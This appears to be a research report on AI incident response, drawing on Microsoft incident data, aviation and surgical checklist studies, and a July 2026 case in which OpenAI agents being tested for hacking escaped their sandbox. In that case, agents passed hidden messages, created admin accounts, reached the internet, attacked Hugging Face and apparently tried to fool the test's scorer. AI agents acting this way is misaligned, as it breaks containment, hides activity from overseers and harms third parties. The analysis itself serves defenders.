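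### Incidents inside Microsoft's cloud

Companies' internal records include the routine failures that newspapers miss. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. They used hundreds of thousands of records to study how the company detected and handled incidents, and a much smaller set of severe, well-documented incidents to study causes and repairs. They compared both sets with incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Microsoft did not let them publish absolute numbers, so they give repair times in unspecified "time units".

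The figure Sidhu and colleagues cite, that people reported 38.3% of incidents, comes from this study. In Microsoft's other services, people reported only 13.7%. The monitors for generative AI services also raised more false alarms, 11.0% against 3.8%. Chen and colleagues note that 45.9% of these services were still in development or preview, and that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. Such monitors can detect a server that stops responding but not a model that returns nonsense, which users are often the first to notice.

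A monitor is built on an expectation of what a failure will look like, so the 38.3% is perhaps the best available proxy for the share of surprises. It is a rough proxy, because engineers may foresee a failure without building a monitor for it. The figure does suggest that many incidents begin without the automatic trigger that a playbook might rely on. Responses to these incidents also started more slowly because more of them had to change teams. Among generative AI incidents, 14.3% of those that people reported had to move from one team to another, compared with 9.3% of those that monitors detected.

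Most of the causes would be familiar to anyone who runs a cloud service. Among severe incidents, 27.2% came from infrastructure such as worn-out processors, 24.5% from configuration, 21.5% from bugs in code, 14.1% from customers' incorrect use and 12.7% from operators' mistakes. Only 14.5% involved bad output from a model or a faulty content filter. In the rest, a service was slow or unavailable, or a deployment failed. Chen and colleagues derived their categories from the incidents, so no incident could fall outside them.

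Although their causes were familiar, generative AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control as incidents in other services, averaging 1.12 time units against 0.65. The gap appeared for every kind of repair. One reason is that a single symptom, such as unexpected output, could result from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse, and each of these needs a different repair.

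Chen and colleagues found that Microsoft engineers resolved incidents faster when they had a troubleshooting guide, the company's equivalent of a runbook. In one example, a monitor raised an alert because more than 4% of a service's calls had failed within an hour. The alert included a link to the guide and a list of errors, which showed that an application's secret keys had expired. The faster repair times are good evidence that guides help with problems like expired keys, but weaker evidence that a guide would speed up an unfamiliar incident. Engineers write guides for problems they have seen before, and those would probably be quicker to solve anyway. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of incidents had a guide or how often the guide fitted the incident.

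Their data on repairs include one of the few direct measurements of improvisation in AI incidents:

| How severe generative AI incidents ended | Share |
|---|---|
| Ad hoc fix | 22.4% |
| Recovery without intervention | 19.7% |
| Rollback | 15.2% |
| Change of configuration | 13.0% |
| Repair or expansion of infrastructure | 12.1% |
| Action by a customer or partner | 10.0% |
| Change of code | 7.6% |

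Chen and colleagues describe ad hoc fixes as "improvised, situation-specific steps". Engineers used them more often in other cloud services, in 54.7% of incidents, even though those services were older, had better monitors and were repaired faster. This counts against reading the 22.4% as the share of incidents for which Microsoft had no procedure. People seem to improvise more when they understand a system well, which fits Weick's view that improvisation draws on experience.

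Engineers also improvised to save time, since standard procedures could take too long while customers waited. In one incident, a malicious user had found a way around the limit on how much work a request could contain. Engineers blocked the user, turned on a check of incoming requests and enforced a maximum size. Blocking a user is one of Mace's generic mitigations, so even an "ad hoc" fix could consist largely of standard actions combined on the spot. The other rows don't show that engineers followed a plan either, because a rollback can be a step in a runbook or one person's guess.

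Microsoft has unusually good tools. Its records also end in February 2024, when few companies let AI agents act on their own, so failures like the invoice agent's would rarely appear in them.

### When a category fits but the procedure doesn't

The number of incidents that look unexpected depends heavily on how broad the categories are. Every incident fits a single category called "AI failure", but nearly every new incident would look unexpected if each past incident had its own category. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether a taxonomy can have a place for every incident "without becoming too coarse to be informative". Narrow categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy based on the AI methods used before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

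The AI Incident Database's most common subdomain, lack of capability or robustness, covers AI systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions, which describes almost any malfunction. It contains 253 of the 261 incidents in its domain. A warehouse robot that punctures a can of bear spray and injures workers would fit, and so would a coding agent that deletes a database. Apart from stopping the system, responding to these two incidents would require almost entirely different work.

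Some of the risks that developers name are just as broad. One model card in Rao and colleagues' catalog lists as a risk that a video model "outputs realistic faces". In a sense, this covers every deepfake scam the model could be used for, but it doesn't help a bank when an employee has just sent money to a fake executive.

A playbook resolves an incident only if several things are true at once, which can be written as

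share of incidents that playbooks resolve = share in an expected category × share of those with a written procedure × share of those procedures that fit

Suppose 95% of a company's AI incidents fall into categories on its risk list. The company has playbooks for 60% of these incidents, and the playbook fits 70% of the time. Playbooks then resolve 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 40%, of all incidents, although 95% were "expected". Most published research concerns the share of incidents that fall into expected categories, which is probably the least informative of the three figures.

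Developers can recognise a type of failure and still have no lasting fix for it, as with false information about real people. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* reports five incidents in which developers tried to delete false information or correct a system's behaviour, but the problem later returned. These failures weren't unexpected, since chatbots are well known for giving false answers.

An unexpected failure can also have a simple response. The flood of AI-written submissions was the one harm that Li and colleagues couldn't find on earlier lists, and the magazines responded by closing the submission page. Advocates of general procedures could fairly cite this case, although the editors still had to find another way to receive stories from human writers.

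### What no database records

None of the databases records whether responders had a playbook, whether they followed it or whether it fitted the incident. Without this information, nobody can calculate the second and third factors in the formula, however many incidents the databases contain.

This is partly because the databases depend on outsiders. A journalist can see that a company withdrew a chatbot, but not whether its staff followed a written plan or debated what to do. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* found that developers and the organisations using AI disclosed few of the incidents in its sample, and acknowledges that incidents involving internal processes were therefore missing or underrepresented.

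Official reports could show how many failures fell outside the expected categories, but the proposed forms mostly collect other information. Sidhu and colleagues compared forms from the European Commission, the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. They found that all three cover the dates of the incident, the systems involved, the causes and the harm. Even the time to recovery may be hard to work out from these forms. The Commission asks for an incident's end date without defining it, so one company could give the day it repaired the system and another the day the harm stopped.

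Microsoft's records are the closest to what is needed, because they show which incidents had a guide and include the engineers' discussions. A researcher with access could read those discussions and mark where engineers stopped following the guide. Other organisations could collect the same information by adding three questions to their reviews: which written procedure applied, at which step people stopped following it, and what they did instead.

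Companies have little reason to publish the answers, since admitting that the plan failed could help a regulator or someone suing them. Wei and Heim warn that fear of punishment discourages reporting, and their warning applies especially here. A confidential system might do better. When Li and colleagues wrote, MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, was developing a confidential repository for AI incidents, where a company could describe a playbook that didn't work without revealing the description to its opponents.

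## How people perform when a procedure fits and when none does

Researchers in aviation, surgery and software have studied how people perform with and without a procedure that fits the problem. AI incident databases don't record whether responders had one. Pilots and surgical teams do much better in emergencies for which they have a good checklist. It is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from the checklist itself, because emergencies without one are usually also strange, complicated or unpractised.

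### What pilots reported

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports of safety incidents from people who work in aviation. Burian and Barshi (2003), in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, searched it for emergencies and found slightly over 250 reports that pilots had filed between January 1999 and July 2000. They kept 107, because the others typically described crews accidentally straying from their assigned course.

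They classed 22 of the 107 as "textbook" emergencies. These generally involve a single malfunction that has a well-written checklist and that crews have often practised in a simulator. One pilot, who had just shut down an engine for the first time in 20 years, wrote that "it felt like I had done it a thousand times before". Crews handled 19 of the 22 textbook emergencies well, but only six of the other 85.

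| Type of emergency | Handled well | Not handled well | Share handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 19 | 3 | 86% |
| Other | 6 | 79 | 7% |
| All | 25 | 82 | 23% |

In one passage, Burian and Barshi seem to say that all 85 of the other emergencies had problems, which doesn't fit their total of 25 successes. A table in *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, a NASA memorandum by Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005), confirms that six of the 85 were handled successfully and 79 had problems.

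These percentages aren't success rates for aviation as a whole. Few emergencies end in an accident, and "not handled well" can simply mean that a checklist was confusing. Pilots also tend to file reports when something has gone wrong, so the memorandum warns readers not to treat the figures as representative.

Suppose, for illustration, that pilots are ten times as likely to report an emergency that went badly as one that went well, whatever its type. To correct for this, we multiply the successes by ten. Textbook emergencies then have 190 successes and 3 failures, a success rate of 98%, while the others have 60 successes and 79 failures, a rate of 43%. This bias would make pilots look much worse than they are, but it wouldn't create the gap between the groups. It could exaggerate the gap if pilots were especially keen to report a strange emergency that had exposed a missing checklist, perhaps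 hoping someone would write one.

Some of the gap also follows from how Burian and Barshi sorted the reports. They describe the well-handled emergencies as ones in which the procedures were well written, easy to use and used as intended. A good checklist was also part of what made an emergency "textbook". A crew that improvised perfectly without a checklist might therefore not have counted as a success.

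The pilots' accounts are more informative than the percentages because they show that many crews outside the textbook group had a procedure, but the wrong one. One crew lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing, tried a checklist written for use in flight, and ran off the end of the taxiway. In another report, the smoke procedure required pilots to switch off certain fans. This was harmless in the air, but on the ground one of those fans was the main source of cooling for the equipment. A third crew went through the procedure for stuck landing gear six times in a row, apparently without any guidance on when to stop. The wholesaler's engineer could make a similar mistake by using the folder's entry on attacks because it was the closest match.

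A checklist can also cause harm when it does match the problem. *The Emergency and Abnormal Situations Project* (Burian, Dismukes and Barshi, 2003) describes a DC-9 crew who had trouble raising their landing gear in January 1996. The checklist solved the problem, partly by having them pull some circuit breakers. A later step, under the heading "Approach and landing", was to reset the breakers. The crew did so about 100 feet above the ground, and the aircraft's systems switched to ground mode. Panels on the wings opened, and the plane lost lift and hit the ground so hard that its nose wheel came off. The crew climbed away and landed on another runway. A longer manual explained that pilots should reset the breakers while taxiing, but the airline had trained them to use only the short version in an emergency.

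### Checklists against memory

Unlike pilots' reports, a randomised trial can show what the same crew would have done without a checklist. The best-known one, which Alexander Arriaga, Atul Gawande and colleagues published in January 2013, took place in a simulated operating theatre. Gawande, a surgeon, said that people in his profession had believed for decades that surgical crises were too complex for simple checklists.

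The trial involved 17 teams from one teaching hospital and two community hospitals in the Boston area, according to AHRQ (2013), the US health research agency that funded it. Each team had anaesthesia staff, nurses, surgical technologists and either a practising surgeon or someone playing one. The teams faced 106 simulated crises, including air bubbles in the bloodstream, severe allergic reactions and an unexplained drop in blood pressure. NEJM Clinician also lists malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to some anaesthetics. Each team used a set of checklists for a randomly assigned half of its crises and worked from memory in the other half.

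Teams missed 6% of the lifesaving steps with checklists and 23% without them. One such step was to call for help within a minute of an abnormal heart rhythm. After the researchers adjusted for the hospital, the scenario, learning and fatigue, the risk of missing a step was 72% lower with checklists (95% confidence interval, 58% to 82%). Every team did better with checklists, and 97% of participants said that if they were the patient, they would want someone to use one.

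This is strong evidence that a good checklist helps people do what they already know they should. However, the teams without checklists were trying to remember an established response rather than improvise a new one, and they remembered 77% of it. The trial therefore compares reading a procedure with recalling it, and every crisis it included had recommended steps. Because the patients weren't real, it measured missed steps rather than deaths.

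*Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites two smaller results that also favor checklists. In a trial in a simulated intensive care unit, checklists raised the number of key actions staff performed from seven to nine. In another, in a simulated surgical ward, they reduced omissions of critical steps from 33% to 10%. According to the same paper, researchers mostly study crisis checklists in simulation because real emergencies are rare and arrive without warning.

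Checklists may help less in ordinary workplaces. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, a randomised trial that simulated emergencies where primary-care staff work, found no significant effect of checklists. This doesn't prove the checklists were useless, but the staff's lack of practical skill may partly explain the result. Many teams struggled to push air into a patient's lungs with a bag and mask, and staff used an adrenaline injector incorrectly in 76% of instances. A checklist can remind staff to give adrenaline, but it can't teach them to use the injector. Similarly, a playbook step such as "restore the previous model version" is of little use to someone who has never done it and has no runbook.

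### Google's threefold claim

The founder of Google's discipline for running large computer services writes in *Introduction* that recording best practices in a playbook produces "roughly a 3x improvement in MTTR" over "winging it". MTTR is the mean time to repair, the average time responders take to get a system working again. Software engineers often quote the 3x figure.

Such an improvement would be valuable. The share of time for which a system works is

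availability = mean time to failure ÷ (mean time to failure + mean time to repair)

If a service runs for 300 hours between failures and takes three hours to repair, it is available 99.0% of the time. Cutting the repair time to one hour raises availability to 99.7% and removes about two-thirds of the downtime, even though the service fails just as often.

But Google gives no data for the claim. It doesn't say how many incidents it compared, which services they affected, or how anyone decided that an engineer was improvising. It also doesn't separate the effect of the playbook from the effect of practice. Google says that a "practiced on-call engineer armed with a playbook" does much better than a heroic generalist, and its engineers rehearse with role-played disasters. The chapter comes from the first edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, which the company has since completely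 rewritten.

A threefold difference could appear even if playbooks had no effect. Suppose familiar faults take 20 minutes to repair and unfamiliar ones take an hour, and engineers write playbooks only for the familiar ones. Incidents with a playbook would end in a third of the time because they were easier. Chen and colleagues' comparison at Microsoft has the same weakness, though its records of real incidents are better evidence than Google's one-sentence claim. An operator could get a cleaner estimate by tracking one recurring alert and comparing repair times before and after somebody wrote its playbook, ideally with engineers who hadn't seen the alert before.

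Google says in the same passage that no playbook, however comprehensive, can replace smart engineers who can think on the fly.

### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, took off from New York's LaGuardia Airport with 155 people on board. About two minutes later, at roughly 2,800 feet, it hit a flock of Canada geese, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The pilots landed on the Hudson River three and a half minutes after the collision. Everyone survived, though five people were seriously injured.

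The usual story is one of brilliant improvisation, but the pilots spent much of those three and a half minutes on a written checklist. NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the report of the US agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructs what they did from the cockpit recordings and interviews. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, flew the plane and talked to air traffic control while the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, read out the checklist for a failure of both engines. It had three parts and ran to three pages. This is the first part, for a plane that still has fuel:

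| Step | What pilots are meant to do | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| a | Start the engine ignition | The captain did it from memory seven seconds after the collision, before asking for the checklist |
| b | Set the thrust levers to idle | Did it |
| c | Fly at 300 knots, the best speed for restarting | Couldn't, as the plane never exceeded 214 knots |
| d | Decide where to land | The captain ruled out two airports and chose the river |
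| e | Turn on emergency electrical power if needed | Checked, and found that the plane had power |
| f | Notify air traffic control | The captain had already done so |
| g | Reset a flight computer | Did it |
| h, i | Switch both engines off, wait 30 seconds, switch them on | Tried one engine at a time; the left was off for about ten seconds |
| j | Check oxygen masks if above 10,000 feet | Didn't apply |
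| k | Start the auxiliary power unit when below 25,000 feet | The captain did it ten seconds after the collision |
| l to o | Turn off the wing heating and try again to restart, using air from the auxiliary unit | Ran out of time |

The most important step was step k, starting the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that drives a generator. Because the captain started it at once, the plane kept its electrical power, and its computers kept the protections that prevent a pilot from stalling it. The NTSB concluded that the crew would never have reached this step if they had followed the steps in the order written.

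The captain's improvisation was near the mild end of Weick's scale, because he took a step that was already written down but took it early. He credited his training in a few basic priorities: keep control of the aircraft, manage the situation and land as soon as possible. The first officer had 37 hours of experience in an A320, but he had just finished training on it and knew exactly where to find the checklist.

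The checklist fitted badly because Airbus had designed it for failures above 20,000 feet. Airliners spend most of their time at high altitude, so a double engine failure is most likely there, and Airbus hadn't considered writing a version for low altitude. Pilots who lose both engines at 30,000 feet have time for several attempts to restart them. On Flight 1549, the geese had damaged the engines beyond any restart, but the pilots had no instrument that could show this. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart them, about a sixth of the time available.

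The instructions for landing in water came last in the engine checklist. Pilots were supposed to set the flaps and check that the wheels were up before descending to 3,000 feet, but Flight 1549 was already lower than that when it hit the geese. Airbus had moved these instructions into the engine checklist in 2005 because crews complained about jumping between procedures, but this made the checklist long and the problem worse.

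Training had the same gap. In US Airways' simulator exercise, both engines failed at 25,000 feet and the exercise ended once the crew had restarted one, usually at 8,000 to 10,000 feet, so pilots never practised landing without engines. None of the other A320 airlines the investigators contacted trained pilots for a double engine failure at low altitude.

The missing guidance may have contributed to the hard landing. The captain believed he was flying at a safe speed, but in the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below the recommended minimum. The plane hit the water at 12.5 feet per second, more than three times the rate that Airbus had assumed. The impact broke open the rear of the fuselage, and the rafts there became unusable. The NTSB blames the low speed partly on stress and an excessive workload. A better checklist might not have prevented the hard landing, though. When pilots later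 practised the manoeuvre in a simulator, only one of 12 usable attempts came close to the angle at which Airbus expected the plane to touch down.

Choosing the river was the least scripted decision, and it was probably right. In simulations, pilots who turned back immediately reached a runway in eight of 15 attempts. But a real crew needs time to understand what has happened, and the one attempt with a realistic delay of 35 seconds failed. A single attempt is weak evidence, and the captain's reasoning is more persuasive. He considered turning towards LaGuardia an "irrevocable choice" that would leave him nowhere else to land if he fell short.

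Investigators also stressed how lucky the crew had been. Visibility was good, the water was calm, boats were nearby, and the plane happened to carry rafts that the route didn't require.

The investigators mainly recommended more procedure, including a checklist for double engine failure at low altitude. FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025) records their conclusion that a crew would have been more likely to finish such a checklist. They also wanted checklists to have exit points, such as an instruction to skip to a later step if the plane is below 3,000 feet. AI playbooks could also have exit points. The first line could be an instruction to go straight to containment if money is leaving the company, so that the responder doesn't spend the first half hour testing for a fault she can't repair.

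### Harder emergencies or missing procedures

Pilots handled 86% of textbook emergencies well and 7% of the others, a gap of 79 percentage points. Surgical teams completed 94% of steps with a checklist and 77% without one, a gap of 17 points. These gaps are not directly comparable, because the surgical researchers counted single steps, while Burian and Barshi judged whole emergencies, in which one mistake could be enough for a poor mark. Comparing them therefore cannot show how much of the pilots' difficulty came from lacking a checklist and how much came from the strangeness of the emergency.

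Suppose a crisis has ten steps and a team's chance of missing each one doesn't depend on the others. A team with a checklist has a 54% chance (0.94^10) of getting every step right, while a team working from memory has a 7% chance (0.77^10). A modest difference at each step becomes a very large difference over the whole crisis. So we can't tell from the pilots' results whether the missing checklist was a small cause or a large one.

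Other causes certainly contributed. Emergencies outside the textbook group often involved several faults at once, so crews had to decide which to deal with first. Stress also makes such decisions harder. According to Burian and colleagues, people under stress focus on whatever seems most threatening and can hold less information in mind, which impairs their ability to analyse a situation and devise a solution. Well-practised physical skills, such as handling the controls, suffer much less than these abilities, which people need for improvising.

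Simulator training had also rarely, if ever, given crews a problem without a checklist, and the checklists nearly always worked. An airline that wanted better results in unfamiliar emergencies could write more checklists or let crews practise without them. The pilots' reports can't show which would help more.

Procedures may also help in emergencies they weren't written for. In April 1988, an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. The crew landed 13 minutes later and estimated that they had completed all or large parts of 17 checklists, mostly from memory. One of them said she had been able to look at the printed versions only twice. No single checklist covered what had happened, but the crew could assemble a response from parts of many, much as Mendonça and Wallace's model of improvisation would predict.

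A better study would put two groups of similar crews through an unfamiliar emergency, give only one group a procedure for it, and repeat the comparison with a familiar emergency. The four results would separate the effect of the procedure from the difficulty of the event. The closest existing work tested airline pilots on unexpected versions of emergencies they had trained for. It kept the crews' skill roughly constant, but not whether they had a procedure that fit.

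### How closely these settings resemble AI operations

Engineers who maintain AI systems have much the same tools and on-call duties as other software engineers, so Google's and Microsoft's experience is the most relevant. The main difference is in diagnosis. Google attributes roughly 70% of its outages to changes in a live system, so responders have an obvious cause to check first, and rollback is a good first guess. AI systems can fail when their operators have changed nothing, as Waymo's cars did when the traffic lights went out. A threefold saving, even if real, might shrink for AI failures because engineers would more often be following steps for the wrong cause.

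Pilots, like people who use AI systems, have to manage automation that they don't fully understand. In 1991, ice damaged both engines of an airliner taking off in Sweden. An automatic feature that neither the pilots nor the airline knew about then increased the engines' power, which made the damage worse. In 1996, a blocked sensor gave a Boeing 757's autopilot a false airspeed. The crew agreed that the backup instrument was correct, but they kept trying to use the automation instead of flying by that instrument, and the plane crashed. Jason Lemkin had a similar difficulty, with much less at stake, when he relied on Replit's agent for advice about the damage the agent had done.

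Pilots' reports also support two earlier worries about AI incidents. One crew became so absorbed in flying by hand, which they rarely did, that they lost track of their descent. A clerk who hasn't paid an invoice manually for two years could easily have the same trouble when the AI agent is off. Another pilot feared that the airline would punish him for delaying customers, and admitted that this fear might have made him reluctant to shut down an engine even if it had been on fire. An engineer who has to take a profitable AI service offline has a similar incentive to wait.

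The best experiment comes from surgery, although surgery is the work least similar to recovering from an AI failure. Researchers could put the right steps on a checklist because doctors have treated these crises for decades and know fairly well what saves lives. The human body also doesn't change every few months, as AI systems do. Engineers understand expired keys and overloaded servers about as well, so a checklist should help them with those failures as much as it helped the surgical teams. But nobody has tested which steps work when an agent has started negotiating with suppliers, so a responder's main problem is working out what to do rather than remembering it.

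The time available differs too. Pilots and surgeons have to think while the emergency continues, but the wholesaler's engineer can block the agent's email in a minute and then take an hour to decide what to tell the suppliers. Improvisers should do better in slower incidents like hers than in the emergencies in these studies, provided that somebody has given her a way to stop the system.

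## The response to the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to go there. OpenAI responded as the source of the attack and Hugging Face as its victim, and both companies later published dated accounts of what their staff did. The accounts show, at least roughly, which steps came from existing procedures and which were improvised.

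*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied the agents' behaviour, not the company's response. Apart from advisers OpenAI hired, nobody outside the company has checked its account of what its staff knew and decided.

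### The warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to training in May, when agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal service meant only to supply them with software packages. By 26 May, some had also used the service to reach the internet, which OpenAI had tried to prevent. An internal team noticed both behaviours at about that time.

On Saturday 27 June, a security monitor flagged agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that the agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

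OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the technical report for including no employee's reasoning. The criticism is fair, because this is the decision outsiders would most like to understand. A plausible explanation is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert that would cause alarm anywhere else could look like a sign that the test was working. The smokejumpers at Mann Gulch similarly explained away signs that their fire was not routine. The responders also seem to have missed the most serious problem, which was that agents had obtained administrator access to the package service the day before. Staff found the evidence only in July.

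The agents kept that access for another week, until their heavy use crashed the service late on 4 July. The next day, responders opened a security incident and found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. They also removed a password that many agents had shared, blocked the route the agents had used, and told the service's developer about the flaw on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

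Staff saved evidence, closed the hole and rebuilt the system, which would have been a quick and competent response to an ordinary break-in. But the same models went back to work and still tended to look for ways round their restrictions. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, they reached the internet again through the rebuilt service, which had been online for less than 48 hours. The responders had treated the flaw as the whole threat, although the agents that kept finding flaws were also part of it. Their mistake fits Gruetzemacher's warning about relaxing containment before removing the threat.

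According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or why communication between the agents mattered, although one team had seen the board in late May and the responders to the June alert had identified it again. The rebuild happened to wipe the board, but the agents had set up another by the afternoon of 8 July, a day or two later.

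### How Hugging Face responded

The agents first extracted information from Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's reconstruction, reports roughly 17,600 actions across the whole campaign from 9 to 13 July, 44% of them on that Saturday. The last action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. The agents had been inside for about two and a half days.

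Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with the detection. The company uses a language model to pick out the security alerts that matter, and the connection between several alerts exposed the attack. This was a success, since Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, but the detection came late. According to noze, several security tools had produced signals, but their severity had not risen as it should have, so the signals were not connected while the attack was under way. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert pages a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". This suggests that the weekend slowed the company down, although the company doesn't say so.

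Containment largely followed standard procedure. Staff fixed the flaws the agents had used to enter, replaced stolen credentials, and rebuilt the compromised machines. They then began replacing other credentials as a precaution. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because the agents had scattered test code that nobody could distinguish from real malicious software. Rebuilding is a general procedure, and it saved responders from examining each file, which could have taken weeks.

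They still had to find out what the agents had done, and the expected method failed. More than 17,000 recorded events were too many to read by hand, so the team asked leading commercial models to analyse them. This required sending the models large amounts of real attack code, and their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused a large part of the work.

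The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company a second time. With its help, they reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the days such work usually takes. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, and that responders found the rest after working out how the agents had disguised their traffic. Hugging Face needed to know which credentials had been taken to be sure it had replaced the right ones.

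This was the mildest kind of improvisation, substituting one resource for another, as with the second pumper truck in Mendonça and colleagues' simulated ship fire. It went smoothly because Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, and it had the staff and machines to run one at short notice. A hospital or a wholesaler in the same position would probably have had no substitute.

### Keeping a model ready

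Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model that they can run themselves "vetted and ready before an incident", so that they don't have to make the same switch mid-incident. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body that gathered nearly 700 security chiefs to discuss the attack, compares such a model to an incident-response retainer, in which a company pays outside specialists in advance to be available in an emergency. The alliance recommends checking that the model can analyse malicious code during a live response, and rehearsing an incident in which the usual model refuses to help.

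Companies can instead ask commercial providers for an exemption. OpenAI has a programme that gives approved defenders fuller use of its models, and it admitted Hugging Face after the attack. But Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the alliance's guidance, argues for SANS that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is". An exemption obtained in advance could still be valuable, especially if the commercial model is better at analysing attacks, but it leaves the company dependent on the provider's safeguards and service, and sends the attack data outside the company. Keeping its own model mainly requires hardware and the work of testing each replacement, because a model left untouched since last year may not be able to handle this year's attacks.

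The advice rests mainly on one incident, and Lee tells readers to discount his enthusiasm. It is still good advice for organisations that can afford it, because the refusal was a predictable result of safeguards that most leading providers use. Like Dodge's escape fire, the improvised step became a recommended procedure, in this case within two weeks.

### How OpenAI found the connection

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

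On Sunday 19 July, at 12:03, an OpenAI monitor raised an alert about unusual use of credentials linked to the package service. The technical report says staff stopped the ExploitGym runs "shortly after" they began investigating, but its table of events shows that they started stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys and gained administrator control of a research cluster. These were OpenAI's own systems, so the delay didn't add to the harm at Hugging Face, which had shut the agents out six days earlier.

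Through the night, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and closed 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also saved the files that the agents had stored in an outside account. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) names as a favourite detail that OpenAI learned it was the attacker by offering to help Hugging Face.

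A routine courtesy led to the most important discovery of the investigation, but only because responders had saved the agents' files before deleting them, as the Coalition for Secure AI's framework recommends.

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its systems, but added that OpenAI's own security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is accurate but incomplete, because the internal alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and concerned later activity. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI didn't know of the breach until a week after it happened, and judges its monitoring inadequate.

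Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the test. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut most of the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the main model's family was shut down, and had locked away the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 28 July, it announced that the model was deactivated. The next day, staff found another saved version from the same family still in light use and shut it down.

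The leftover version probably posed little danger by then, since responders had closed the routes to the internet. But it shows that stopping a system can be harder than it sounds. A research company may have dozens of saved versions of one model running under different projects, and responders need a list of them to stop them all. OpenAI is now building tools that would let responders halt tests by the type of job, agent or task, so it evidently had no adequate tool in July.

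### Planned, improvised and missed

Neither company has published the internal playbooks its staff used. This section therefore counts a step as planned if it was a standard measure or came from a process that already existed.

| Group | Steps |
|---|---|
| Planned and effective | Hugging Face cut network access, replaced credentials and rebuilt from clean copies; OpenAI saved the agents' files and, on 20 July, blocked the test |
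| Planned but misjudged | OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June; OpenAI resumed tests on 7 July; Hugging Face counted on commercial models to analyse the attack |
| Improvised and effective | Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2; OpenAI tracked down the remaining versions of the model, apparently without a tool for the job |
| Missed by both | Early signals that nobody put together; the connection between the two companies' incidents, until 20 July |

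Most of the measures that worked were standard. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) likewise lists large-scale credential replacement and rebuilding from clean copies among the successful measures, along with the AI-assisted reconstruction. None of these is specific to an attack by AI agents, and none depended on knowing what the agents wanted. That was fortunate, because accounts of their goal differed. OpenAI said on 21 July that the models had been after the test's solutions. Five weeks later, METR concluded that the models already knew how to produce the answers and had mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

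The most damaging errors were in deciding when to use the standard measures and when to lift them. Once OpenAI's staff had decided to stop a test and take a service offline, they did both competently. A playbook that only described those steps in more detail would not have helped much.

Both companies missed the early signals for similar reasons. SANS reports that the agents' first probes of Hugging Face each looked too minor to escalate. At OpenAI, different people each saw only some of the signals in May, June and July. All three of OpenAI's main alerts also came on weekends (the second on the day after the Fourth of July), when the people who understood the models best may not have been at work.

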